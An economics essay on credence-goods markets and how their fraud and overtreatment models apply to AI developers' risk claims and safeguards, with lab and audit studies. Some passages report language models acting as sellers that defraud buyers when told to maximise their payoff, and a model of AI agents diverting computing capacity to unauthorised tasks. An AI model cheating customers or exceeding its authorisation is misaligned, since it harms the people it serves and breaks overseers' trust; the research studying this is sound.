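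Buyers who shop around can also give sellers a reason to lie. In *A Theory of Fraud and Overtreatment in Experts Markets*, Alger and Salanié (2006) study a market that is perfectly competitive except that buyers depend on the seller's diagnosis, though they can reject the seller's recommendation. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, buyers in this model can verify only some of what goes into a treatment.

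An honest diagnosis helps the seller's rivals, because a buyer who learns that he needs only the minor treatment can buy it wherever it is cheapest. If the seller recommends the major treatment to everyone, the buyer doesn't learn which treatment he needs and would need another diagnosis to find out. She overtreats him to keep him uninformed, so that he does not look for a better price.

In Wolinsky's model, by contrast, the same freedom to leave prevents cheating. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about what buyers can see and what sellers can gain by lying. Equal margins would keep sellers honest if buyers could see the whole treatment, but Alger and Salanié's buyers see only part of it. A rule that made the rest visible might therefore do more good than one that encouraged second opinions.

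A seller may also respond to rivals by not giving advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *Experts vs. discounters* (2009) gives the example of a driver whose ignition fails. He lets a mechanic find the faulty part, makes an excuse and buys the repair from a cheaper garage that offers no diagnosis. In the working-paper version, they explain that mechanics find it hard to compete because buyers cannot see diagnostic effort. A mechanic has to set prices that convince buyers she is making the effort, which lets rivals undercut her.

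### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Under separation, the buyer pays one expert for the diagnosis and another for the treatment. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) calls this perhaps the simplest way to ensure honest service. The diagnosing expert gains nothing by recommending unnecessary work, and the treating expert may do only what the diagnosing expert has prescribed. The usual example is doctors who prescribe drugs and pharmacists who sell them.

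Separation also removes the motive for fraud in Alger and Salanié's model. An adviser who has already been paid for her diagnosis loses nothing if the buyer takes it to the cheapest seller.

Separating diagnosis from treatment gives up economies of scope, and it becomes expensive when whoever provides the treatment has to repeat much of the diagnosis. This happens in much surgery but not in prescribing drugs, which is why Dulleck and Kerschbamer think separation suits pharmacies better than operating theatres. Losing these economies may also affect the quality of care. Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler, who found that having the same provider diagnose and treat coronary artery disease raised costs but, under some conditions, improved patients' health.

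An adviser who does not sell the treatment may have little reason to get the diagnosis right. If she earns the same flat fee whether she investigates or guesses, separation removes her reason to exaggerate but does not reward her for investigating. Wolinsky warned in 1993 that separation would create new incentive problems for the diagnostician and might be hard to sustain.

Bester and Dahm show how a contract could solve this problem. In their model, the buyer can try the cheap treatment first and move to the expensive one if it fails. Only he knows whether the cheap treatment worked, so the contract has to rely on what he reports.

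If one expert both diagnoses and treats, she should earn little after a failure so that she has a reason to diagnose carefully. But if the buyer pays little after a failure, he may claim that a successful treatment failed. This conflict gets worse as the delay caused by a failed treatment becomes more costly. With two experts, the buyer can pay a large total after a failure while the diagnosing expert receives only a small part of it, which gives her a reason to be careful without giving him a reason to lie. Bester and Dahm prove that where the two tasks can be separated, a contract of this kind always achieves the best possible outcome.

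This is a stronger case for separation than the usual one, because it covers careless as well as dishonest diagnosis. But it depends on the buyer noticing when a treatment has failed, since otherwise the contract cannot tie the adviser's pay to the failure.

Payments between the two experts can also undo the separation. At prices of 3 and 8, the treating expert earns 1 more on a major treatment than on a minor one, so she could pay the diagnosing expert up to 1 for each exaggerated diagnosis. Equal margins would remove the profit from exaggeration, but she might still pay for the referral itself. At prices of 6 and 10, for example, she would pay up to 4 for a customer who would otherwise go to a rival. The diagnosing expert would then have a reason to favour whichever seller paid most, even if the diagnosis was honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several models by Roman Inderst and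 Marco Ottaviani in which financial advisers receive commissions from the companies whose products they recommend.

Referral fees can arise without corruption. *Information acquisition, referral, and organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) models two experts who can both do a job. Which of them can do it at lower cost depends on the client's case, and finding that out takes effort. When one can refer the client to the other for a fee, only one of them investigates and refers, and the result is inefficient. Bringing them into one organisation, where the referring expert bears the other's costs, restores efficient referral, but the expert who receives the client then has less reason to work hard because she no longer bears her own costs.

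### When one expert has to do both jobs

Emons asks what can keep sellers honest when separation and second opinions are both too expensive. In his model, buyers can see the repair but cannot tell from the outcome whether they needed it, because a product in good condition may fail and a faulty one may keep working. Each seller has a fixed number of working hours and charges separately for diagnosis and repair, and whether she is honest depends on how busy she is.

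Suppose a diagnosis takes one hour, a repair takes four, and a quarter of products need repair. Honest service then takes two hours per customer on average, so a seller with a 40-hour week can serve 20 customers. If 30 are waiting, she compares what she earns per hour on each task. She is honest if she charges four times as much for a repair as for a diagnosis. If she charges more than that for a repair, she repairs every product she diagnoses. If she charges less, she skips necessary repairs to fit in more diagnoses.

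If only 12 customers come, honest work takes the seller 24 hours. She has 16 hours left and no other use for them, so she can sell four unnecessary repairs at no cost to herself. Any positive price for repairs gives her a reason to sell them.

In Emons's equilibrium, competition solves this problem too. When sellers have more capacity than buyers need, they undercut one another until diagnosis and repair are both free, so unnecessary work earns them nothing. Sellers who enter a market with excess capacity never recover their investment. Potential sellers therefore enter at random, with a probability that makes their expected profit zero, and the market can end up with too many sellers or too few. Emons suggests that licensing could set the number at the efficient level.

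His account of idle capacity is more convincing than this solution, which requires total demand to be an exact multiple of what one seller can serve. If buyers need the capacity of seven and a half sellers and eight are open, free repairs are no longer an equilibrium, because a seller who raises her price slightly keeps the customers whom the others cannot serve. Once she charges for repairs, she also has a reason to recommend unnecessary ones to fill her spare hours.

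## What the models predict for AI developers

In the models so far, whoever pays for the treatment also suffers if it fails. With AI, a developer may pay for the filter on its own model while strangers suffer if the filter is too weak. A selfish expert may then want to tell the opposite lie.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are made up for illustration and describe no real company.

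Suppose a developer sells protection against AI-assisted attacks. A basic service costs the developer 2 to provide and sells for 3, while a strong service costs 6 and sells for 8. The margins are 1 and 2, so the developer earns 1 more from each customer who buys the strong service instead of the basic one. If 500 customers need only the basic service, the developer gains 500 by exaggerating the danger so that they all buy the strong one. The customers pay an extra 2,500, of which 2,000 covers the cost of protection they do not need. As in the basic model, equal margins would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

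Now suppose the developer releases a model to the public and pays for the safeguard itself. A strong safeguard costs 4 more than a weak one. Without it, there is a 10% chance of harm worth 1,000, so spending 4 would prevent an expected harm of 100. But the developer compares the 4 only with the share of that harm it expects to bear through damages, lost customers or a worse reputation, so it supplies the strong safeguard only if that share is more than 4%.

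A developer that expects to bear less than 4% of the harm gains by understating the danger, because an honest report could oblige it to pay for the strong safeguard. A regulator who believed the chance of harm was 10% would demand that safeguard. If the developer could persuade the regulator that the chance was below 0.4%, the regulator would put the expected harm at less than 4 and have no reason to insist.

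The 4% threshold is low because the safeguard is so cheap compared with the harm. It rises quickly if the safeguard costs more or the harm is less likely, even where the safeguard is still worth its cost to society:

| Extra cost of the strong safeguard | Chance of harm without it | Expected harm | Share the developer must expect to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 10% | 100 | 40% |
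| 4 | 1% | 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5 | 80% |

Delaying a release is probably among the more expensive safeguards. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought no developer could realistically hold capabilities back while its competitors deployed theirs. A developer that cares about strangers will accept a higher cost than these figures indicate, but it still has to compete with others that care less.

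### One company with both incentives

A large developer can face both temptations at once. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, and Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Alarm about attackers helps sell Mythos, while Fable's users mostly want the safeguards not to block their requests. The filters may have become more accurate, but a user who gets fewer refusals cannot tell whether that is the reason.

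A developer can exaggerate risk in one market and understate it in the other without contradicting itself. The claims "attackers with AI threaten your network" and "our own safeguards are adequate" may both be slanted even if both are true, so looking for inconsistent statements is a poor way to detect the slant. The two incentives may restrain each other somewhat, since a warning alarming enough to sell security products could also lead a regulator to demand stronger safeguards on the developer's own model.

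### Where AI departs from the standard model

**Harm may be rare.** In the basic model, an undertreated buyer soon notices that his problem persists, but a weak AI safeguard may not lead to harm for years. Suppose an observer thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong, preventing all harm, or weak, leaving a 10% chance of harm each year. A year without harm lowers the probability that it is weak only from 50% to 47%, and five such years lower it to 37%. If the annual chance of harm is 1%, five years without harm lower the probability only to 49%. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work, and the developer itself may mistake luck for sound judgement.

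**The developer created the hazard.** A mechanic loses nothing by reporting a fault she did not cause, but a developer that reports a dangerous ability is reporting on its own product. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that those who find a risk they cannot yet mitigate may have strong reasons to suppress the information unless they are protected from the legal or reputational consequences of disclosing it. This gives developers a reason to stay silent even when the safeguard costs little.

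The developer can also change how much protection other people need. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that decides when attackers and defenders each get its new system. An attacker only has to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender has to find it, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it. Releasing the system to both at once can therefore leave defenders worse off than before. Giving defenders early access helps them, and it is also the laboratory's best choice when Landolt and colleagues fit the model to data on real vulnerabilities and estimates of AI capabilities.

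The laboratory's interests align with the defenders' partly by assumption, because its payoff is the defenders' welfare minus the cost of delaying release. A developer interested only in revenue from the general release would want a shorter head start for defenders, while a developer that charged them for early access might want a longer one.

**Outsiders are not parties to the sale.** In the basic model, the seller has a financial reason to treat buyers well because buyers who expect bad treatment pay less. Outsiders who might be harmed by misuse of an AI system pay nothing, so they can't put the same pressure on the developer. The customer and the developer may agree on a weak safeguard because it costs less and blocks fewer requests. Equal margins could make the developer's diagnosis honest, but neither the developer nor the customer would have a financial reason to act on an honest report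 of danger to outsiders.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a similar oversight by investors. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners did not authorise. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone. Each investor allows for their own exposure to this loss but ignores their effect on its probability, so under some conditions the market invests too much in AI.

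Firms can also pay to control their agents better, but Pinter finds that spending more on control does not necessarily raise welfare. If all firms spend more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert capacity. Moving some money from AI capacity to control can be better for welfare.

**Danger claims reach other audiences.** Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies have to disclose such risks, and investors may sue over an omitted one, so a long list is weak evidence of what the company believes. Mowshowitz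 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission is unsurprising, since the law requires a prospectus to inform people who might buy shares.

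A warning can also make money for companies that did not issue it. Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (2026) described stronger demand for cybersecurity software after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) reported that the shares of 13 security companies fell in April but were up 64.4% for the year by early November. Many things besides AI announcements could have moved those shares. But if other companies get most of the extra sales, a developer has less to gain by exaggerating the risk.

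*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that a laboratory can publish only dangers it can prove, which rules out exaggeration. In the model, a warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

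In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but overall the warnings make an accident slightly less likely. A larger reward for reporting raises the two publication rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning and accidents become more likely. Ding counts publicity among these rewards, and sales of a security product would presumably have the same effect. With the smaller reward, if laboratories can warn defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

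### When users cannot recognise a safer model

In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) ask whether a company would build a more reliable AI model if most users could not tell that it was more reliable. Two firms each choose between an ordinary model and a reliable one, which makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to develop and run. A firm that builds the reliable model can pay for truthful certification, such as an outside audit, but only some users understand it. The firms then set their prices. Users choose by price, speed and familiarity, and those who understand the certification also consider reliability.

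The paper is algebraic, but invented numbers show how the market can fail. Suppose a more reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth 4 to each user, but its slower speed reduces that benefit by 0.5 and it costs 0.5 more per user to run. Each person who uses it adds 3 to total welfare. But if only a quarter of users understand the evidence, the average user values the extra reliability at just 1, and the slower speed and higher running cost cancel that out.

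With moderate brand loyalty, the reliable firm charges 1.5, its rival charges 1, and each gets half the market. Their margins are the same, so the reliable firm earns nothing extra to cover its development costs. If those costs are 1 per user in the market, neither firm builds the reliable model, even though half the users would each gain 3, an average benefit of 1.5 per user.

Certification helps, though perhaps not much. Under one assumption about its cost, the firm's best policy raises the share of users who understand from 25% to 34%. The firm would then build the reliable model only if development cost less than about 0.06 per user, although society would benefit at any cost up to about 1.6. Zhang and colleagues call such a gap a quality trap.

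Legal liability can lead a firm to build the reliable model even if users remain ignorant, because it makes the ordinary model more expensive to supply. In this example, expected damages of 2 per user would be enough to make one firm switch. A minimum standard that banned the ordinary model would raise total welfare by 1 per user in the market, but only if the firms stayed in business. Each would earn 0.5 before development costs of 1, so they would have good reason to leave.

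Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave fraud and overtreatment out of their model, and the users in it suffer from the errors themselves. Their result still suggests that honest diagnosis may not be enough, since even truthful evidence of quality earns little if few customers understand it. In practice, customers often have little evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only three companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, disclosed evaluations of how well their safeguards worked.

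### When business customers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the buyers as businesses that understand what they are buying. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, faces the penalties or loss of reputation.

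The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates its own fee, decides whether to add more training and chooses how much to sell. Extra training makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, although a firm's own data suits its business better.

The provider has a reason to invest even though it pays for no accidents, because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model. But it has to share the benefit with them. Suppose training would cost the provider 60 and save each of ten firms 10 on its own safety work. The industry would gain 40. If the provider can recover only half of each firm's saving through its fee, it gets back 50 and loses 10, so it does not do the training. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do it, but each bargains alone.

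The firms themselves, by contrast, invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the industry as a whole. If competition is strong enough, the firms also invest more than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so this result does not show that the firms' products are too safe. Including that harm can raise or lower the best level of investment, since safer AI also lowers costs, and firms that sell more may have more accidents.

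In this model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, but strict ones can make firms give up the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it can reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

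Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the results should not be applied to them. The provider invests in safety because its customers pay for accidents and will therefore pay for a safer model. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads a traveller has a reason to complain to the provider. It has much less reason to pay for a filter against weapons research, because the victims of an attack would be strangers who would probably never connect it with the agency.

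### Predictions to check

An honest but cautious developer can look like one that exaggerates, so the most direct test is to compare its risk estimate with one from a competent tester who has nothing to sell. If developers respond to money as these models assume, we should see the following:

- Developers rate a danger higher than independent testers do when they profit from selling protection against it, and lower when they pay for the safeguard and outsiders bear the harm.
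- Understatement gets worse as safeguards become more expensive, for example when a rival's release makes delay more costly.
- Developers are quicker to fix filters that block too much than filters that block too little.
- Developers disclose more about capabilities than about risks, and more about which safeguards they use than about how well those work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found both patterns, although companies may also withhold details to avoid helping attackers.
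- Safeguards become stronger when developers have to bear more of the harm, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.
- Outsiders who inspect internal test results find proven dangers that the developer never published, and they find them more often at the most advanced companies.

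## Laboratory experiments with expert sellers

Often only the mechanic knows whether a car repair was necessary. In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign each buyer's problem, so they can count every unnecessary or inadequate treatment. They can also add one buyer protection at a time and see what changes.

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 undergraduates play the basic model's game for money. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In the simplest version, a computer paired each buyer with a random, anonymous seller every round. After each round, the buyer learned his payoff, from which he could work out whether he had been cured and what he had paid. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could start. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and participants earned €14 on average.

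The researchers switched four features on or off: the liability rule, verifiability, competition and reputation. Competition let buyers compare four sellers' prices and choose among them, and reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The combinations made 16 versions of the market, and each student played only one.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

These are the results without competition or reputation:

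| | Neither protection | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trades that took place | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Serious problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Minor treatments billed as major | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 6.44 | 7.77 | 7.46 |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
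| Seller's average profit | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |

Efficiency here is the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved. Zero means they did no better together than if nobody had traded.

The theory predicted no trade in the version without liability or verifiability, and full efficiency in the other three. Liability had roughly the predicted effect, but verifiability made almost no difference. With neither protection, nearly half the possible trades still went ahead, though buyers earned 1.00 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by not trading.

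Buyers learned this slowly. Without liability, buyers traded in the next round 57% of the time if their treatment had worked and 32% of the time if their seller had undertreated them. Trade declined over the 16 rounds.

With neither protection, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment every time, while 29% always supplied the minor treatment and charged for the major one. With verifiability alone, 16% always treated correctly and 39% always supplied the minor treatment. Sellers had few chances to undertreat, though, since an average seller in the unprotected market traded in about seven rounds and saw only three or four serious problems. And since 88% of minor treatments carried the higher price, at least some of the sellers who treated everyone correctly probably overcharged.

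### Why seeing the treatment did not help

In theory, verifiability leads sellers to choose equal margins and then to treat honestly. Both steps failed.

Only about 4% of price lists had equal margins. The most common list, 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, made up 38% of the lists in the market with verifiability alone. These prices look fair because the buyer and seller gain equally from honest treatment, 4 each from a minor treatment and 2 each from a major one. But since the seller's profit is twice as large on the minor treatment, she gains by undertreating. About 95% of price lists gave sellers an incentive to undertreat.

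With verifiability alone, sellers who posted equal margins still overtreated 40% of buyers with minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major one. A seller who resents earning less than her customer can make their gains equal, without earning any less herself, by giving him the major treatment he does not need.

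Dulleck and colleagues think that such feelings explain why the theory failed. The theory predicts the worst possible behaviour in the unprotected market, so a few generous sellers can only improve the outcome. When margins are equal, it predicts the best possible behaviour, and a few resentful sellers can only make the outcome worse. Under a liability rule alone, a resentful seller has no cheap way to hurt anyone, because overtreating costs her money and takes nothing more from the buyer.

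They worked out this explanation after seeing the data, but it has some independent support. In a companion experiment with fixed prices, they found that most sellers cared about the buyer's payoff as well as their own, some wanting to help and others to harm. In their 2009 working paper, Dulleck and colleagues had also tested a second set of predictions, which assumed that sellers had some concern for their customers. These predictions fitted the data better wherever the two sets differed.

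Buyers may have contributed too. An overcharged buyer usually still makes a profit and never finds out he was overcharged, so he has less reason to leave the market than an undertreated buyer, who loses money and knows it.

In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested that drivers ask mechanics to leave replaced parts in the boot. After the experiment, they and Sutter concluded that this could not be an effective remedy.

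Envy probably influences a company less than it influences a student who can see that her customer is about to earn more than she is. The pricing problem seems more likely to carry over to AI developers. Students who knew every cost and had nothing else to think about almost never chose equal margins, so a developer is unlikely to set them by accident.

### A liability rule no court could match

The liability rule worked because the software did not let sellers choose the minor treatment for a serious problem. No buyer had to discover undertreatment, prove it or wait for compensation. The result shows how much a market gains when undertreatment is impossible, which is different from the gain when it is illegal.

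Courts often cannot measure whether a treatment worked. Dulleck and colleagues ask, for example, how anyone could prove the presence or absence of pain. In their game, a seller saves 4 by undertreating. If cheated buyers could sue for the 10 that the cure would have been worth, undertreatment would still be profitable unless at least 40% of them won. The experiment tested only the equivalent of a 100% success rate, so it does not show how sellers would behave at 20% or 60%.

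The rule also raised prices. Buyers paid about 0.7 more on average than in the unprotected market, although their profits more than doubled.

Overtreatment was rare in all four of these markets, at 3% to 6% of the cases where it was possible, but sellers seldom chose prices that rewarded it. In the market with verifiability alone, the rate rose from zero when the minor treatment was priced at 7 and the major one at 8, to 38% when the prices were 4 and 8. In medicine, where overtreatment is a larger problem, somebody other than the doctor usually sets the prices and an insurer pays them. Doctors are also often unsure of the diagnosis, which gives those who can be sued good reason to choose the stronger treatment. The students in the experiment always received a perfect diagnosis for free.

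### Competition made treatment cheaper, and reputation made buyers trusting

Without liability, competition and reputation had these effects:

| | Trade, neither protection | Undertreatment | Efficiency | Trade, verifiability only | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither competition nor reputation | 45% | 53% | 18% | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% | 60% | 38% | 30% |
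| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Both | 85% | 64% | 14% | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Competition cut prices by about 2 and brought in many more buyers, but it did not make sellers treat them better. With the liability rule in place, competition mostly shifted profit from sellers to buyers. Buyers' average profit rose from about 2 to more than 4.5, while sellers' fell to about 1.2, less than they would have earned by refusing to trade.

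In the unprotected market, reputation made buyers more willing to trade and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Buyers earned 0.75 on average, no more than they did without reputation. Dulleck and colleagues warn that letting sellers build a reputation may make customers too trusting.

Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found much larger benefits from reputation in a similar game in which every cheated buyer finds out. In the credence-goods game, a seller who always supplies the minor treatment cures half her customers, and those customers think well of her. Buyers in that game also knew only their own history with each seller.

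Verifiability failed on its own but did better where buyers could also compare prices and recognise sellers. Under those conditions, the table shows efficiency of 46% with verifiability and 14% without it. The 46% is still only about half of what the liability rule achieved.

### Second opinions and separate prescribers

The possibility of a second opinion can deter sellers from overtreating. *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports an experiment on markets where experts both diagnose and treat. It compared markets without second opinions to markets where buyers could get them at a high or low search cost. Overtreatment was significantly lower when buyers could pay for another opinion. With the lower search cost, buyers asked for many more opinions, but overtreatment fell no further.

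A possible reason is that sellers responded more to the threat of a check than to how often buyers carried it out. This would fit the deterrent effect that theory predicts, but not sellers calculating the odds precisely, because more checking should have made lying less profitable.

Extra opinions made the market more efficient when the search cost was low, because buyers and sellers together saved more on unnecessary treatment than buyers spent on those opinions. Efficiency did not rise when the search cost was high. A regulator who required a second opinion on every AI system could therefore reduce overtreatment but still waste money if those opinions were expensive.

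The experiment concerns overtreatment, so it is more relevant to a developer selling security products than to one skimping on its own filter. Even for overtreatment, its results may be optimistic. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) showed real computer repairers that a customer already had another opinion, but this made repairs neither cheaper nor more successful.

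Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested the more drastic remedy of separating diagnosis from treatment. In their baseline market, one physician both prescribed and treated, and there was a good deal of overtreatment and a little undertreatment. They then required a different physician to diagnose and prescribe for free. Overtreatment fell, but undertreatment rose and offset part of the gain.

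Theory had not predicted even the small amount of undertreatment in the baseline. One explanation for the increase in undertreatment is that the prescribers were careless because they worked for free. Another is that they were trying to save patients money. The difference matters for AI because better pay might make an independent evaluator more careful, but it would not correct a habit of favouring the cheaper remedy.

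In a further version, the prescribing and treating physicians each set their own price, and efficiency fell. The two prices together often exceeded what the patient could expect to gain, so he stayed away. If a visit is worth 8 to him, a prescriber who charges 3 and a treating physician who charges 6 may each think their price is reasonable, but neither gets a patient. In theory, the physician with more bargaining power should have taken more of the profit, but in the experiment bargaining power hardly mattered.

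These results favour separation with a regulated or jointly agreed fee for the diagnosis over letting each side set its own prices. They do not show who should pay that fee. A free diagnosis is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but testing a frontier AI system takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

### Language models as sellers

Economists have also had language models play the seller. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a one-round version of the game with four competing sellers.

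When Claude played both the buyers and the sellers, every buyer bought if there was a liability rule and none did otherwise. As the seller, Claude cheated when told to maximise the seller's payoff. It treated buyers honestly when told to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller, but the buyers could not see this instruction and still did not buy without the rule.

People did better in Erlei's experiment with American adults recruited online, where about two-thirds of buyers traded with human sellers even without either protection. Only 44% to 50% traded when the seller was Claude. With a liability rule, buyers trusted Claude and human sellers equally.

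The buyers' caution was justified. In one version, Erlei gave Claude data from 300 human buyers' decisions. With verifiability, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal margins on both treatments, a sign of honesty in theory. Two-thirds of buyers came, and Claude supplied the minor treatment to all of them, although it earned no more by doing so. This contradicts the theory's assumption that a seller with nothing to gain will be honest.

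Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most did so, and a small majority of those chose an objective that took some account of the buyer. With neither protection, 53% of buyers picked a Claude that maximised the seller's payoff when the objectives were hidden, because it tended to charge the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objectives, 11% picked it, and the share choosing one that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum.

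This is a large improvement for a rule that only requires disclosure. It worked because the researchers guaranteed that Claude was following the displayed objective. A developer can also publish its model's objectives, but outsiders would need a way to check them. The sellers also did not know that buyers might see their choice of objective, so the experiment does not show which objectives they would choose to attract customers.

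Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the full 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers, and compared the results with those of the 936 students. With competition and no reputation, sellers undertreated this share of serious problems:

| Seller | Neither protection | Verifiability only |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% |
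| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the combined payoff | 6% | 3% |

A one-sentence instruction made more difference than any market rule in the table. But the honest sellers who were maximising the combined payoff set prices so low that they lost money without verifiability.

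The GPT-5.1 buyers responded to price levels but not to margins. Once competition had lowered prices, nearly all of them bought, and they kept buying from sellers who cheated them. A seller with any customers typically served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two among the students.

The fraud rates deserve more weight than the income figures. Without protection or reputation, the sellers maximising their own payoff undertreated almost everyone, yet total income was about 15 per round. If half of all problems are serious, undertreating everyone would produce only 12 on average. These buyers may by chance have had more minor problems than usual, which would make comparisons of income between markets unreliable.

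"No stated objective" is also less neutral than it sounds. The prompt included instructions for GPT-5.1 to stay in character and find a strategy, and a reminder that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model that treats this as a game to win might behave differently when advising a real customer. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026.

### From students to companies

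In the student experiment, four points were worth one euro, so a seller who undertreated a buyer saved exactly €1. Many sellers did so. This does not show that a company would do the same for a billion euros, because a company has more to gain from cheating but also more to lose, including lawsuits, resignations and the loss of its customers.

The amount of cheating also varies a lot between experiments. With neither liability nor verifiability, the students overcharged 88% of the time when they had the chance. In Erlei's one-round game, only 15% to 20% of the American adults chose to overcharge, although around 30% planned to cheat at least one of four buyers. The difference is hard to explain because the participants, prices and number of rounds all differed. The effects of the rules were more consistent, since in both experiments liability substantially increased trade and verifiability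 alone did not. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which remedies work than to how much fraud to expect from an AI developer.

Experience may also matter. In the unprotected market, undertreatment and overcharging became more common over the rounds, which Dulleck and colleagues read as a sign that some sellers were learning to exploit their position. Companies have years to learn the same thing. But a student decides alone, while a decision about a safeguard involves engineers, executives and sometimes a board. One of them might object where a lone student would have kept quiet, or each might assume that somebody else has checked.

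In the students' game, undertreatment also harmed only the customer who had paid the seller, and he learned of it within minutes. The students may have shown restraint partly because they were dealing with a particular customer, while a developer may never meet the people harmed because its filter is weak.

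## Undercover customers and reforms of drug prescribing

The student sellers knew they were in an experiment. To study sellers who don't know, economists run audit studies, in which a trained customer visits garages or clinics and describes the same problem in the same words each time. The researchers know what is wrong with the car or the patient, so they can tell a needless remedy from a necessary one. They can also change one thing about the customer and see whether the advice changes. Researchers have tried the method on the standard examples of credence goods that Dulleck and colleagues list, including repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

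### Cars, taxis, computers and teeth

The economist Henry Schneider sent undercover customers to garages with a test car and published the results in 2012. Mechanics often recommended work the car did not need and often missed work it did. A garage has more to lose by cheating a regular, but customers who seemed like possible regulars did not get significantly better service than those who seemed to be passing through. Carelessness or lack of skill seems more likely than greed to explain the missed faults, because a mechanic who overlooks a fault loses the income from repairing it.

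In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues varied what taxi passengers in Athens seemed to know. Drivers took significantly longer detours, a kind of overtreatment, with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to be overcharged through a manipulated bill, but apparent income made no difference. The drivers adapted the fraud to what the passenger could not check. Buyers of AI security who can audit an invoice but not a threat assessment should therefore worry more about the assessment.

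Sellers may also cheat more when someone other than the customer is paying. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter named this response in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*. Ordinary moral hazard is the carelessness of a customer who does not bear the cost, and second-degree moral hazard is the seller's reaction to the carelessness he expects.

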